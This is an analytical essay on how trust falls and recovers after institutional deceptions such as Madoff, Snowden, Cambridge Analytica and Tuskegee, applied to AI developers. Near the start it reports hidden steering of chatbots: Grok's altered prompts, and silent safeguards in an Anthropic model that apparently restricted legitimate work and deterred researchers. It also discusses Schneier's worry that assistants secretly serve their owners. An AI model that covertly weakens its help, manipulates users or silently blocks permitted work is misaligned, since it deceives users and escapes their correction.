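DiResta thought developers could not remove their values from a model and should disclose them. She proposed that they publish their system prompts with a history of changes, disclose when they adjust a model in response to news or an executive's decision, and keep audit trails of the model's outputs. She warned that xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts might prove to be "transparency theater". She did not predict how long the damage to trust would last, so her essay supports the worry about hidden steering more than a forecast of permanent loss of trust.

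After the Fable 5 episode, some users described how doubt could spread beyond the work that Anthropic meant to restrict. Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, trains his own models to rank its results. He couldn't tell whether that might count as frontier AI development. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers had the same difficulty and were very hesitant to use the model. It added that users' complaints had helped Anthropic correct oversensitive filters. With a hidden filter, users wouldn't know when to complain, so mistakes could persist and the restriction could grow without anyone outside the company noticing.

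### A short loss that is mostly talk

People may denounce a company and go on using its product because the product is good. In his Interconnects article attacking the Fable 5 policy, Nathan Lambert also called the model "definitely the smartest model available to the general public". A programmer who gives it up in protest has to accept a weaker tool, and perhaps rebuild software and change habits that depend on it. Meanwhile, news coverage shifts to other subjects. Future revelations may also surprise fewer people than critics expect, since two thirds of US adults had little or no confidence in tech leaders when Pew asked in November 2026.

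The best-developed research on this pattern concerns privacy. People say they care about privacy but consent to tracking they could refuse, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Route Fifty's *Why people don’t demand data privacy* (2025) argues that this is hardly a contradiction, because companies often make opting out confusing and tedious on purpose. It disputes the common response that people would opt out if companies explained things better.

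Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, named this condition digital resignation. People who are digitally resigned want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider this a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview on a University of Sydney site, Draper added that a sense of powerlessness can discourage both individual and collective action. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, describe a similar process in which people come to accept the accumulation of data as inevitable.

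These scholars explain why people keep using a company's products after a privacy scandal, but they don't argue that people forgive the company. Someone can be resigned and still deeply distrustful. The claim that trust itself recovers quickly needs other support, such as fading attention or satisfaction with the product.

Commentators have begun to describe AI in similar terms. MediaPost's *AI Has A Trust Problem* reported a Morning Consult finding that nearly two thirds of Americans distrust AI, including 36% who do not trust it at all, and joked that use kept climbing anyway. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) said the labs' public messaging showed little concern about the backlash, but suggested they might regret this once they had gone public and were trying to turn critics into customers.

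*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct relationship between students' trust in a chatbot and their intention to use it. Students who trusted the chatbot more tended to find it more useful and easier to use, and through those judgements trust had a significant indirect association with intention. Trust here meant confidence in the answers rather than in the company's honesty. If the pattern holds more widely, a revelation about a developer's motives might not affect use much unless people also come to think the answers are worse.

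Hidden steering could easily make users think the product is worse, since a chatbot that secretly gives weaker help is less useful to them. A social network that sells its users' data still shows them their friends' photographs, so more people may leave after a steering revelation than the privacy cases suggest. Trust may also matter even while use is rising. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI had risen from 18% to 34% in a year, and that trust was concentrated among the major brands. ChatGPT was both the most used and the most trusted, which could be because people choose the chatbot they trust most or because they come to trust the one they know best.

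### The company's response decides

Gillespie and Dietz think organisations can often repair trust, though most respond to scandals too late and too evasively. They divide the repair into two kinds of work. One is to make another offence harder by adding rules, monitoring and punishments and removing incentives to misbehave. The other is to give people positive reasons for trust, for example by apologising, compensating victims and keeping new promises.

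After dishonesty, they expect constraints to work better than good behaviour, because a dishonest company can also put on a display of honesty. This is also why one lie outweighs many truths. They expect people to give more credit for constraints that a company adopts voluntarily, because a company may comply with a regulator's constraints only to avoid punishment and look for ways round them.

In the first of their process's four stages, the company acknowledges the failure and stops any cause it already knows about. It then investigates, reforms itself and apologises where it was responsible, and finally checks whether the reforms worked. Reuters Events summarises their advice for the first one to three days, which includes sharing all the known facts, not blaming others, and considering whether to delay an apology until responsibility is clear.

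Gillespie and Dietz argue that large failures have several causes even when one person seems to be at fault. Nick Leeson's trading destroyed Barings Bank, but they hold that the bank's culture, management and weak controls made it possible. By this standard, xAI made a poor start in February 2025, when a cofounder publicly blamed a new employee. The equivalent question for xAI is how one person could change Grok's political instructions without anyone stopping it. The company later promised to publish the prompts and check changes more strictly, which was closer to what Gillespie and Dietz recommend, but Grok was praising Hitler within two months. They also warn that reforms must be consistent across the whole organisation, and that repair is much harder after repeated offences.

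Anthropic did better with Fable 5, since it quickly admitted a bad decision and removed the secrecy. But an apology and a fast fix cover only the first stage and part of the third. Gillespie and Dietz would also want a public account of how the company came to approve the hidden version. That account might reveal more faults and lower trust further for a while. They expect voluntary disclosure to make up for this, but say the effect has been little studied.

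The framework is a theory of how employees regain trust in their employer, and employees can see whether anything has changed, which chatbot users mostly can't. Some of its components have experimental support, though experiments on apologies have had conflicting results about whether admitting guilt helps after dishonesty. The evidence for the full process comes largely from case studies. *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey) follows a British utility that tried to win back trust after a fraud and data-manipulation scandal. *The Recovery of Trust* (Dietz and Gillespie, 2012) draws on cases of organisational failure and concludes that repair is arduous but achievable. A case study can show that a company recovered after following good advice, but not whether it would have recovered anyway.

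### Less trust may be the right result

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill said that she would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. On this view, a fall in trust does not necessarily need repairing. Her example is the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. They trusted him too much, and an early revelation that destroyed their trust would have saved them money.

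Someone who learns of WhatsApp's hidden instructions and then looks up the regulator independently has lost some trust and is better off. But if news about one developer makes people equally suspicious of an honest rival, they have become more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

O'Neill is also wary of treating audits as a way to produce trust. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she observed that much auditing had generated a lot of mistrust. She thinks an audit is worth having when it reveals whether someone is trustworthy and so gives people a reason to grant or refuse trust. She told Times Higher Education that performance metrics can create perverse incentives, which suggests that a published transparency score might encourage developers to raise their score without becoming more transparent. In a lecture on a University of Cambridge site, she said that all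 guarantees are incomplete and that even elaborate safeguards must rest on trust at some point.

The security expert Bruce Schneier applies a similar distinction to AI in *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI*. He calls online services "double agents" because people use them as if they worked for the user, when they secretly work for their owners. His first example is Google, whose founders warned in 1998 that advertising gave search engines an incentive to provide worse results. Google later sold ads anyway, at first in separate boxes and then mixed in with the results.

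Schneier expects AI to make the problem worse, and warns that people will trust these systems before they deserve it. People talk to a chatbot in ordinary language, so they tend to treat it as a friend and find it harder to remember whose interests it serves. A personal assistant will also know far more about its user than a search engine does. If it recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether the hotel is the best choice or has paid the developer a commission.

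He considers transparency essential but not enough, because someone can corrupt a model in ways that even people who read its training data wouldn't detect. He also thinks the commercial temptation is too great for large technology companies to resist. He proposes open-source public models that those companies neither own nor control.

Public ownership would remove the motive to favour advertisers, but governments have political motives, and Schneier himself warns about official demands for surveillance. Open code would not fully solve the problem either, if inspection can miss corruption. O'Neill's advice to place trust intelligently is hard to follow because it takes evidence, and the user of a secretly steered chatbot has almost none. Users who refused to trust any chatbot would avoid deception, but they would lose a lot of accurate and useful help.

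### Where the views part

Slovic's argument implies a large loss of trust, while research on resignation implies that much of this loss may never affect how much people use the developer's products. Both could be right about the same scandal. Researchers would learn most by following people who trusted the developer beforehand and could easily switch to another, since people who already distrust it have little trust left to lose.

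**Duration.** If people conclude that a company has a dishonest character, time alone gives them no particular reason to change their minds. If they are only briefly angry, trust should recover even if the company does nothing. Gillespie and Dietz predict instead that companies guilty of similar deceptions will end up with different levels of trust depending on how they respond. This is hard to test, because a company that responds well may have been better run or better liked to begin with.

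**Spread.** Tirole's model shows how suspicion of a group can trap its honest members. But rivals may gain if customers who are angry with one developer switch to another. Dean Ball was predicting that one company's conduct would count against the others when he complained that the Fable 5 policy supported the case against AI "labs". The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a test of whether that happens in the car industry.

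People presumably reason about liars in much the same way whether the lie concerns a nuclear plant or a chatbot, but their experience of the two differs. Few people have ever inspected a nuclear plant, while many use a chatbot daily and feel able to judge it, even though using it can't reveal the steering. The attachment Schneier describes could make users forgiving or make the deception feel more personal.

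**Disclosure and audits.** In Tirole's model, general suspicion does not persist if customers can see past conduct clearly enough, which is an argument for any audit that really finds cheating. Slovic's students responded to a board that could close the plant, so an auditor may need power as well as access. Schneier doubts that inspection can find everything. Companies also have a reason to avoid disclosure, since the backlash against Anthropic began with a passage it had published itself.

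## How much trust is lost

Four famous deceptions each became public on a known date, so researchers could compare what people said or did before and after. They are Bernard Madoff's investment fraud (December 2008), a sham vaccination campaign that the CIA ran in Pakistan (July 2011), the American surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed (June 2013), and the harvesting of Facebook users' data for the consultancy Cambridge Analytica (March 2018). The measured loss of trust ranges from almost none to about two thirds of the people who had trusted a company. Much of that difference depends on whether researchers measured survey answers or behaviour.

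### Vaccines and savings

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm this. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to give hepatitis B vaccinations in the city. The workers did not know the real purpose. The *Guardian* exposed the scheme that July, two months after American forces had killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and now cited Afridi as evidence that vaccinators could be spies.

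*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) used difference-in-differences to estimate how the news affected vaccination. Pakistani parents usually decide about the polio vaccine in a baby's first three months, so the news could influence decisions about children born after July 2011 but came too late for most of those born before that spring. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared the change between these age groups across districts. They expected a bigger fall in vaccination where a coalition of Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008, because parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's claims.

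In the sample, 42% of children had a vaccination card showing a first polio dose. After the news, this share fell by an extra 5.8 percentage points, or about 14% of the 42%, for each standard deviation of Islamist support (roughly the distance between a typical district and the average one). Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to those at the 10th. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated 12–20% per standard deviation across several vaccines in the discussion paper but 9–13% in a summary for the Cato Institute.

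Parents seem to have refused vaccines rather than lost access to them. Vaccination drives remained about as frequent in Islamist districts as elsewhere, and the Taliban did not start killing vaccinators until July 2012, when the study's range of birth dates ended. In districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children also became less likely to consult a formal doctor. Each standard deviation increase in support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, enough to roughly double the average.

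Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann could not separate the effect of the CIA's deception from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. In the districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates changed little after the news, even though the mainstream press had covered the scheme. Rates fell more where more people got their news from informal sources such as religious leaders. The revelation seems to have done most of its damage where an organised group kept repeating it and adding false claims. Their method also could not detect a loss that was equal in every district, although the steady rates in the least Islamist districts suggest that any such loss was small.

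Madoff's fraud gives a similar measurement for money. He pretended to invest new clients' deposits but used them to pay existing clients. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) studied how the fraud's exposure affected other investment advisers. Their sample of almost 4,000 American firms excluded Madoff's own and those that had allegedly invested with him. The researchers took the names and addresses of about 10,000 victims from court records, then compared advisers whose clients lived in states with many victims per head to those whose clients lived in states with few.

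Advisers lost an extra 4.9% of the money they managed for each standard deviation of exposure to victims. When Gurun and colleagues measured exposure by the location of an adviser's offices instead, firms in postcodes with victims lost about 6.7% more than the others. They estimated total withdrawals at $363 billion, or about 5% of the roughly $7 trillion managed by the firms in the sample. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of those withdrawals. The $363 billion total is the least reliable of these estimates because it assumes that withdrawals are zero where there are no victims and rise in proportion to the number of victims.

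Some of the money went into banks, where deposits grew about 4% more in postcodes with a Madoff victim than in other postcodes. The withdrawals also put some advisers out of business. About 2.7% of advisers closed in 2009 or 2010, and a one standard deviation increase in exposure raised the risk of closing by 1.2 percentage points.

The fraud came to light during the 2008 financial crisis, when investors had other reasons to withdraw money. Madoff had also targeted older, wealthier Jewish investors, so the people around his victims may have differed from investors elsewhere. Gurun and colleagues compared advisers within the same state or county and allowed for local house prices. They also matched exposed advisers with unexposed ones of similar size, in places with a similar age, income and religious mix, and the estimates barely changed. Before the fraud came to light, clients had not been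 withdrawing money faster from exposed advisers than from the rest. This is strong evidence for a non-experimental study, though Madoff's victims may have had unusually cautious neighbours in ways the data did not record.

### Searches, articles and accounts

Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting people's communications on a huge scale, partly through companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Most people could not give up the internet in response, but they could avoid subjects that might attract attention.

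Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google searches to look for an effect of the revelations about NSA surveillance. They chose some search terms that might interest the government and others that would be embarrassing if a friend saw them. *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (Lumley, 2014) summarised their finding that US searches for terms of interest to the government fell slightly while searches in general kept growing, and that other countries showed no such change. In a note published by Wittes (2014) in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker acknowledged many reasons to have expected no effect, including that the revelations might interest few people.

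Lumley, a statistician, found the result interesting but objected to a claim on Twitter that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. He also noted that the other privacy-sensitive searches had fallen by a similar amount. Either people feared that the NSA would see their searches for pornography, or something other than fear of the government caused both declines.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) reported a larger drop on Wikipedia. He counted the monthly views of 48 English-language articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views fell from 2.78 million a month before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19%. He also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the revelations, allowing for Wikipedia's total traffic. The gap between the lines in June 2013 implied an immediate drop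 of almost 30%.

The 19% is the more reliable figure. One of the 48 articles was about Hamas, which usually drew about 70,000 views a month. It drew more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. If we replace both spikes with an ordinary month, average views still fall by about 20%. But the 2014 spike exaggerates the immediate drop, because it comes near the end of the data, where it tilts the second trend line upwards and makes it start too low.

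Penney's study had no true control group, because surveillance could worry any Wikipedia reader. Part of the fall in page views may therefore have had another cause. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to several of these articles shortly before Snowden's revelations, and their interest would have faded anyway.

In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch found very few signs that Americans were protecting themselves. The number using Tor, software that hides what a person does online, rose by at most 10%, or about 15,000 people. The share of people searching for "privacy" on Bing rose by no more than 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born that July. Preibusch had no comparison group either, and his baseline was only the three weeks before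 the revelations.

His results and Penney's can both be right, because skipping an encyclopedia article takes no effort, while using Tor means installing it and putting up with slower browsing. Marthews and Tucker, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), later concluded that mass surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect on what people do online. The evidence suggests that some people avoided sensitive subjects, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and total Google searches kept growing.

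In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the gap between what people said and what they did was much wider. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the consultancy, which had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook later said up to 87 million people might be affected. Most had never taken the personality quiz that collected the data, but one of their friends had.

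The Ponemon Institute, a research firm that studies privacy, asked Facebook users whether the company was committed to protecting their personal information. In 2017, 79% agreed, but only 27% did about a week after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Yet Facebook reported 184 million daily users in the United States and Canada at the end of 2017 and 185 million in each of the next two quarters. In Europe, daily users fell about 1% in the spring of 2018, from 282 million to 279 million, which Facebook attributed to the EU's new privacy law.

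Neither measure has a comparison group. Ponemon's question was about privacy, the subject of the scandal, so it probably recorded a larger fall than a question about general trust would have. Facebook's count would miss many people who cut back, because someone who opens the site once a day counts the same as someone who spends three hours on it. In a Pew survey that May and June, 42% of American adults who used Facebook said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone. Some would have done so before the scandal, and others probably came back. But if Pew's respondents remembered correctly, people's habits were less stable than the company's totals suggest.

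Facebook faced a similar situation after Snowden's revelations in 2013. According to Preibusch, the company reported that trust fell but that people used the site as often as before.

### Why answers and actions differ

People can act on distrust more easily when they have an alternative. An investor who had stopped trusting advisers could move the money to an insured bank account. Leaving Facebook was harder, because users also had to persuade friends and relatives to leave, and Instagram, one of the most popular alternatives, belonged to Facebook. In Pakistan, distrustful parents turned to spiritual healers, homeopaths and traditional birth attendants, who were available but were poor substitutes for a doctor.

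The stakes were also higher for investors and parents than for Facebook users. Madoff's victims had lost their savings, and many Pakistani parents feared for their children, while the typical Facebook user whose data reached Cambridge Analytica risked seeing a political advertisement aimed at their personality. People can act on a fear even when they misjudge the danger. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann knew of no evidence that the CIA's vaccines were unsafe, but a child who missed the polio vaccine faced a real risk.

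How much trust people lose also depends on whether they see themselves as victims, or as likely to be next. The best evidence is a comparison of boys and girls within the Pakistani study. The Taliban's rumours were largely that vaccines made girls infertile. Boys and girls in the same district had the same vaccinators and the same alternatives, but for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, first doses of two of the three vaccines fell by about 3 percentage points more among girls. That difference is hard to explain except by what parents thought the vaccine would do to their daughters.

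In the United States, Gurun and colleagues likewise found that the rise in bank deposits disappeared about ten miles from the nearest Madoff victim, although the whole country had seen the news. Withdrawals from advisers were also greater in states with both many victims and a large Jewish population. Investors reacted most when they were likely to know a victim or have something in common with one. Most Facebook users, by contrast, learned about Cambridge Analytica from the news and could not point to any harm to themselves.

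Advisers who also offered financial planning, and so probably knew their clients better, largely escaped the extra withdrawals, which suggests that a good relationship with clients protected them. Clients appear to have paid less attention to the actual risk of theft. Advisers who hold their clients' cash can steal it more easily, but they did not lose significantly more money than advisers who don't.

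Part of the gap between surveys and user figures comes from how each measures trust. Distrust shows up in user figures only when it outweighs everything else the service offers, while some people who answer a survey during a week of hostile headlines are expressing anger and do not plan to leave.

People sometimes change their behaviour more than their answers suggest, so we can't just discount what they say by a fixed amount. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* contrasted the fall in Wikipedia traffic with a Pew survey in which most Americans approved of electronic surveillance. It also described a survey in which 77% of Muslim Americans said they knew no other Muslims who had changed what they did online to avoid scrutiny. One explanation it offered was that people may not want to admit such things over the telephone.

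Penney had the same problem. He asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid the subjects of his 48 articles if they knew the government was monitoring them. On average, they said they were slightly unlikely to do so (2.62 on a scale from 1, very unlikely, to 5, very likely). Traffic to the articles still fell by about a fifth, though surveillance may not have caused all of the drop.

### When trust is already low

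A headline reporting that trust in a company fell by 20% could mean a drop of 20 percentage points or the loss of a fifth of the people who had trusted it. The difference is largest when trust is low to begin with.

| Trust before | After a fall of 20 points | Share of trusting people lost | After a relative fall of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 59% | 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 33% | 13% | 61% | 26% |

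The 79% in the first row is Facebook's level before Cambridge Analytica. The 33% in the last row is Pew's figure for Americans with confidence in tech leaders. A fall of 20 points from 33% removes about 60% of those who had confidence, which it seems fair to call a collapse. A relative fall of 20% removes only 6.6 points, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the existing confidence in place.

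A low starting level also makes it misleading to compare scandals by percentage points lost. Ponemon's figure for Facebook fell by 52 points, from 79% to 27%, a relative fall of 66%. An AI developer that started at 33% and lost the same proportion of the people who trusted it would drop 22 points, to about 11%. Measured in points, its loss would look less than half as large as Facebook's.

The word "collapse" can also make a scandal look more important than it was. Suppose that after hidden steering is revealed, a newspaper reports that only 13% of people still trust AI companies. Readers may blame the revelation for the other 87%, even though 67% of people had little or no confidence beforehand or gave no answer.

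Distrust can also deepen without changing the headline figure. Pew's 33% combines people with a great deal of confidence and people with a fair amount, while 45% had little and 22% had none. If half of those with little confidence lost it completely, the share with none would double to about 44%, but the headline figure would still be 33%. When most people already have little or no confidence, pollsters need to report the share giving each answer to show a scandal's effect.

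A modest loss of trust may be hard to detect. If trust fell by a fifth from 33%, the 6.6-point drop would barely exceed the 6-point margin of error of a difference-in-differences estimate with 1,000 respondents per poll. One poll could easily put the loss at 10 points and another at 3, so newspapers could report anything from a collapse to hardly any change.

### Large losses or mostly talk

Slovic's argument that trust is much easier to destroy than to create fits the survey evidence on Facebook. If Ponemon's figures are roughly right, about two thirds of the users who believed in the company's commitment to privacy stopped believing in it after one scandal. But behaviour changed much less, even in the cases where people reacted most strongly. Investors withdrew about 5% of their money from advisers, and views of sensitive Wikipedia articles fell by about a fifth. The largest effects were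 on vaccination in the most Islamist districts, where the Taliban were campaigning against vaccination. None of the studies found that most people stopped using a service that was still available. All four scandals were unusually prominent, so a typical revelation would probably have a smaller effect.

Scandals usually cause a lot of anger but little change in total use. Facebook is the best example, and Google searches also kept growing after Snowden's disclosures. The anger still has practical consequences. After other scandals, investors gave up years of possible returns by moving money into bank accounts, some advisers went out of business, and some Pakistani children probably caught polio because their parents had refused the vaccine.

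Total use can also hide changes in what people use a service for. Some Wikipedia readers started avoiding articles about terrorism, which could happen without the site losing any readers. After a revelation of hidden steering, people might similarly keep using a chatbot to draft emails but stop asking it about its developer's competitors, or for help with work it might secretly be doing badly. A developer that tracked only weekly users would miss this. It would learn more by tracking how often customers use the chatbot for tasks where a secretly weakened answer would harm them most.

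## How long the loss lasts

Most measurements of trust after those scandals stop within about two years, so researchers have had to follow older betrayals for longer to learn whether trust comes back. One team also staged a betrayal in a laboratory, where it could vary whether the person at fault had lied.

### After Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following several hundred poor black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progressed untreated. Doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and let them believe that the examinations, which included painful spinal taps, were part of their treatment. Penicillin became the standard cure in the mid-1940s, but the doctors withheld it and discouraged the men from seeking help elsewhere. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*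 points out that the researchers published updates for other doctors. The public learned of the study only in 1972, when Jean Heller of the Associated Press reported it.

In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) asked whether the news had kept other black men away from doctors. They compared black men with other groups, before and after 1972, and at different distances from Tuskegee. A before-and-after comparison alone could not show this, because hospital desegregation and new public insurance were improving black Americans' access to care in the same period.

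Suppose that after 1972 older black men near Tuskegee made 2 fewer visits to the doctor each year, while older white men there made 0.5 fewer, so the gap between them widened by 1.5 visits. If the same gap widened by 0.5 visits in distant states, the estimated effect of the news is the difference, 1 visit. Comparing black and white men in the same place removes the effect of anything that affected both, such as a hospital closing, and comparing near places with distant ones does the same for anything that affected black men across the country. The estimate can still be wrong if something else after 1972 affected black men in particular, and affected them more the closer they lived to Tuskegee.

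Alsan and Wanamaker studied people aged 45 to 74, since younger adults mostly see doctors for reasons they can't put off, such as childbirth or injury. For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, black men made 1.29 fewer visits a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to black women, a fall of 20% to 30% from their earlier average. They also became less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, which suggests they arrived sicker. Men with little education and low incomes, who had most in common with the victims, accounted for most of the fall in visits. For each standard deviation of proximity, death rates among older black men rose by about 4% relative to white men and about 7% relative to black women.

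In the working paper, these results imply that life expectancy at 45 fell by up to 1.4 years for black men, about 35% of the gap between black and white men in 1980. In the version later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the estimate is 1.5 years, which is still given as 35% of that gap and is also about a quarter of the gap between black men and black women.

The change between versions matters little compared with the dispute over whether the effect is real. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* objected that a circle around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where black patients could have received worse care for many reasons. It also doubted that black men and women had kept their fears from each other. If they had shared them, women make a poor comparison group.

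Alsan and Wanamaker answer the point about geography fairly well. Their results held when they looked only at the South, and they found no similar pattern when they compared black women with white women. A general decline in care for black southerners should have shown up in both tests. They also repeated the analysis with every other area in their data in place of Tuskegee, and the effect was larger for Tuskegee than for 92% to 98% of the substitutes. That is decent evidence, though at the 92% end about one substitute in twelve produced an effect at least as large. If women did share men's mistrust, comparing men with women would understate the effect.

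*The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a reanalysis in *Econ Journal Watch*, rejects the finding on deaths, calling its theory unsupported and its methods faulty. It concludes that there is no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised black men's mortality, but accepts that the study could plausibly have created mistrust. Mistrust would shorten a man's life only if it led him to see doctors less often and so miss care that would have prolonged it. It seems reasonable to treat the fall in visits as fairly well supported and the loss of life expectancy as disputed.

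Neither result establishes that the mistrust lasted for decades. Alsan and Wanamaker concentrated on the short and medium term and acknowledged that persistent effects were harder to identify. Their direct evidence on mistrust comes from the 1998 General Social Survey, an American poll in which people said whether they trusted doctors' judgement and whether they suspected that the medical system would deny them treatment they needed. Black men closer to Tuskegee were more mistrustful, 26 years after the news. But the survey began only in 1972, so nobody can check whether men in the area had been just as mistrustful before.

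Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005), in *The legacy of Tuskegee and trust in medical care*, doubted that the Tuskegee study explains present-day mistrust. In their telephone survey of 277 African-American and 101 white adults in Baltimore, black respondents mistrusted medical care more, but they were no more likely to know about the study, and knowing about it did not predict mistrust. Brandon and colleagues concluded that the racial difference probably comes from broader history and people's own experiences.

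These findings conflict less than they seem to. Baltimore is hundreds of miles from Tuskegee, and Alsan and Wanamaker's method detects only effects that weaken with distance. People whose parents stopped seeing doctors in the 1970s can also inherit their wariness without ever learning the reason for it. A survey of 378 people in one city could easily miss a modest effect. It may mainly show that Tuskegee is one cause of mistrust among many.

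Evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic is ambiguous in the same way. According to *Memory of Tuskegee impacted vaccine uptake among Black Americans in the South* (2024), researchers at the University of Georgia found that black residents near Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbours to get vaccinated. In interviews for *COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance and Access Among Black and Latinx Communities*, one participant mentioned the Tuskegee experiment and wondered whether someone was setting certain vials aside for black patients. But participants also described current experiences of being ignored. A fifty-year-old scandal may still cause distrust because people keep having experiences that fit it.

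Hearings on the study led to the National Research Act of 1974, but the government did not apologise until 1997, when President Clinton gave a speech quoted in *The Legacy of Tuskegee*. Mistrust near Tuskegee was still measurable a year later, but nobody knows how much greater it would have been without the reforms, or whether an apology in 1972 would have done more good. Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman (2020) suggested in *The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* that training a more diverse group of doctors might do most to rebuild trust.

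### Parishes that did not recover

Tuskegee was a single event, so anything else that happened in 1972 can distort the results. The sexual abuse scandals in the American Catholic Church give much better evidence on duration, because they broke in different places and years. *Losing my religion* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2015) identified 3,024 scandals between 1980 and 2010 and dated each from the first newspaper article reporting the accusation. Most of the alleged abuse had happened decades earlier, so the date of the news had little to do with anything else going on in the parish. The paper compared postcodes that had a scandal with those that did not, and found that both had followed the same trends beforehand.

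Each scandal eventually reduced the number of people working for religious organisations of all denominations in the postcode by about 3%. Catholics made up about 30% of the population in the affected counties, so if the whole loss fell on Catholic institutions, they lost roughly a tenth of their staff. The number of Catholic schools fell by about 5% per scandal. Lawsuits could have forced a parish to dismiss staff even if nobody had stopped attending, so Bottan and Perez-Truglia also looked at survey answers from people raised Catholic. The share of them attending services more than once a month fell by about 12 percentage points in the long run.

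The damage grew for the first few years and then levelled off. More than ten years after a scandal, participation and giving were still below their earlier levels. Charitable giving fell by about 1.3% in the long run, but a study covering only the first three years would have found a fall of 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The survey suggests why the effect took time. Many Catholics who left the Church initially joined another denomination, where Bottan and Perez-Truglia think they may have kept giving similar amounts. After about three years, most of those who had left reported no religion. The lost donations came to an estimated $2.4 billion a year nationwide, compared with about $3 billion in lawsuits and other direct costs over forty years.

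Changes in behaviour can outlast the distrust that caused them. A closed school seldom reopens, even if local parents come to trust the Church again. Families who have spent several years doing something else on Sunday mornings may have no strong feelings about the bishop and still not go back. The loss is still real for the institution, but it can persist because of habit and closures as well as memory.

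People who left the Church did not generally give up their faith. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no significant change in belief in God or an afterlife, and they could rule out a fall as large as the one in attendance. Attachment to the Church also seems to have affected how people responded. *Losing the faith*, a study of parishes in Philadelphia, found that a church's link to an accused priest reduced the kinds of involvement typical of occasional Catholics. But regular attendance also fell in the national survey, so the scandals did not drive away only nominal members.

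### A lie on top of a loss

The Tuskegee doctors and the Church both hid serious harm, so we can't tell from either case how much of the effect came from the harm and how much from the deception. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the two in an experiment with 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22.

Participants played a game for money with a partner they never met. In each round they received $6, which they could keep or pass to the partner. If they passed it, the experimenters tripled it to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. Passing the money measures behavioural trust, since it pays only if the partner is fair. The partner was fictitious and scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even in rounds when they kept their money.

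Half the participants received false messages before the first two rounds. The first read, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you," and the second repeated the offer. The other half received no messages. The partner took everything twice in both groups, but only the first group had been lied to. Before the third round, some participants in each group received a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some nothing.

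The table shows how much each message changed the share of participants who passed, in percentage points, as estimated from the model Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the results. The first row compares people who were lied to with people who were not, when neither group heard anything more. The other rows compare people who received a promise or apology with otherwise similar people who received neither.

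| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise, no earlier lie | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Promise after a lie | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology, no earlier lie | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |

By the third round, both groups trusted the partner equally little. Once the partner started behaving well, people who had only lost money soon trusted the partner again, while many who had also been lied to kept their $6. If there had been no lie, a promise brought a large and immediate recovery in trust, though good behaviour alone achieved nearly as much by round 6. After a lie, the promise did little at first. The apology had no significant effect in either case, but it offered no explanation or compensation.

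Schweitzer and colleagues established that deceived participants were less likely than undeceived ones to pass in round 6, when participants had seen only three fair returns. They based their conclusion that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers on extending the fitted curves beyond the end of the game, where the curves level off with about 89% of the undeceived passing and about 52% of the deceived. The experiment lasted only an hour and a half, and the gap might have closed after thirty fair rounds.

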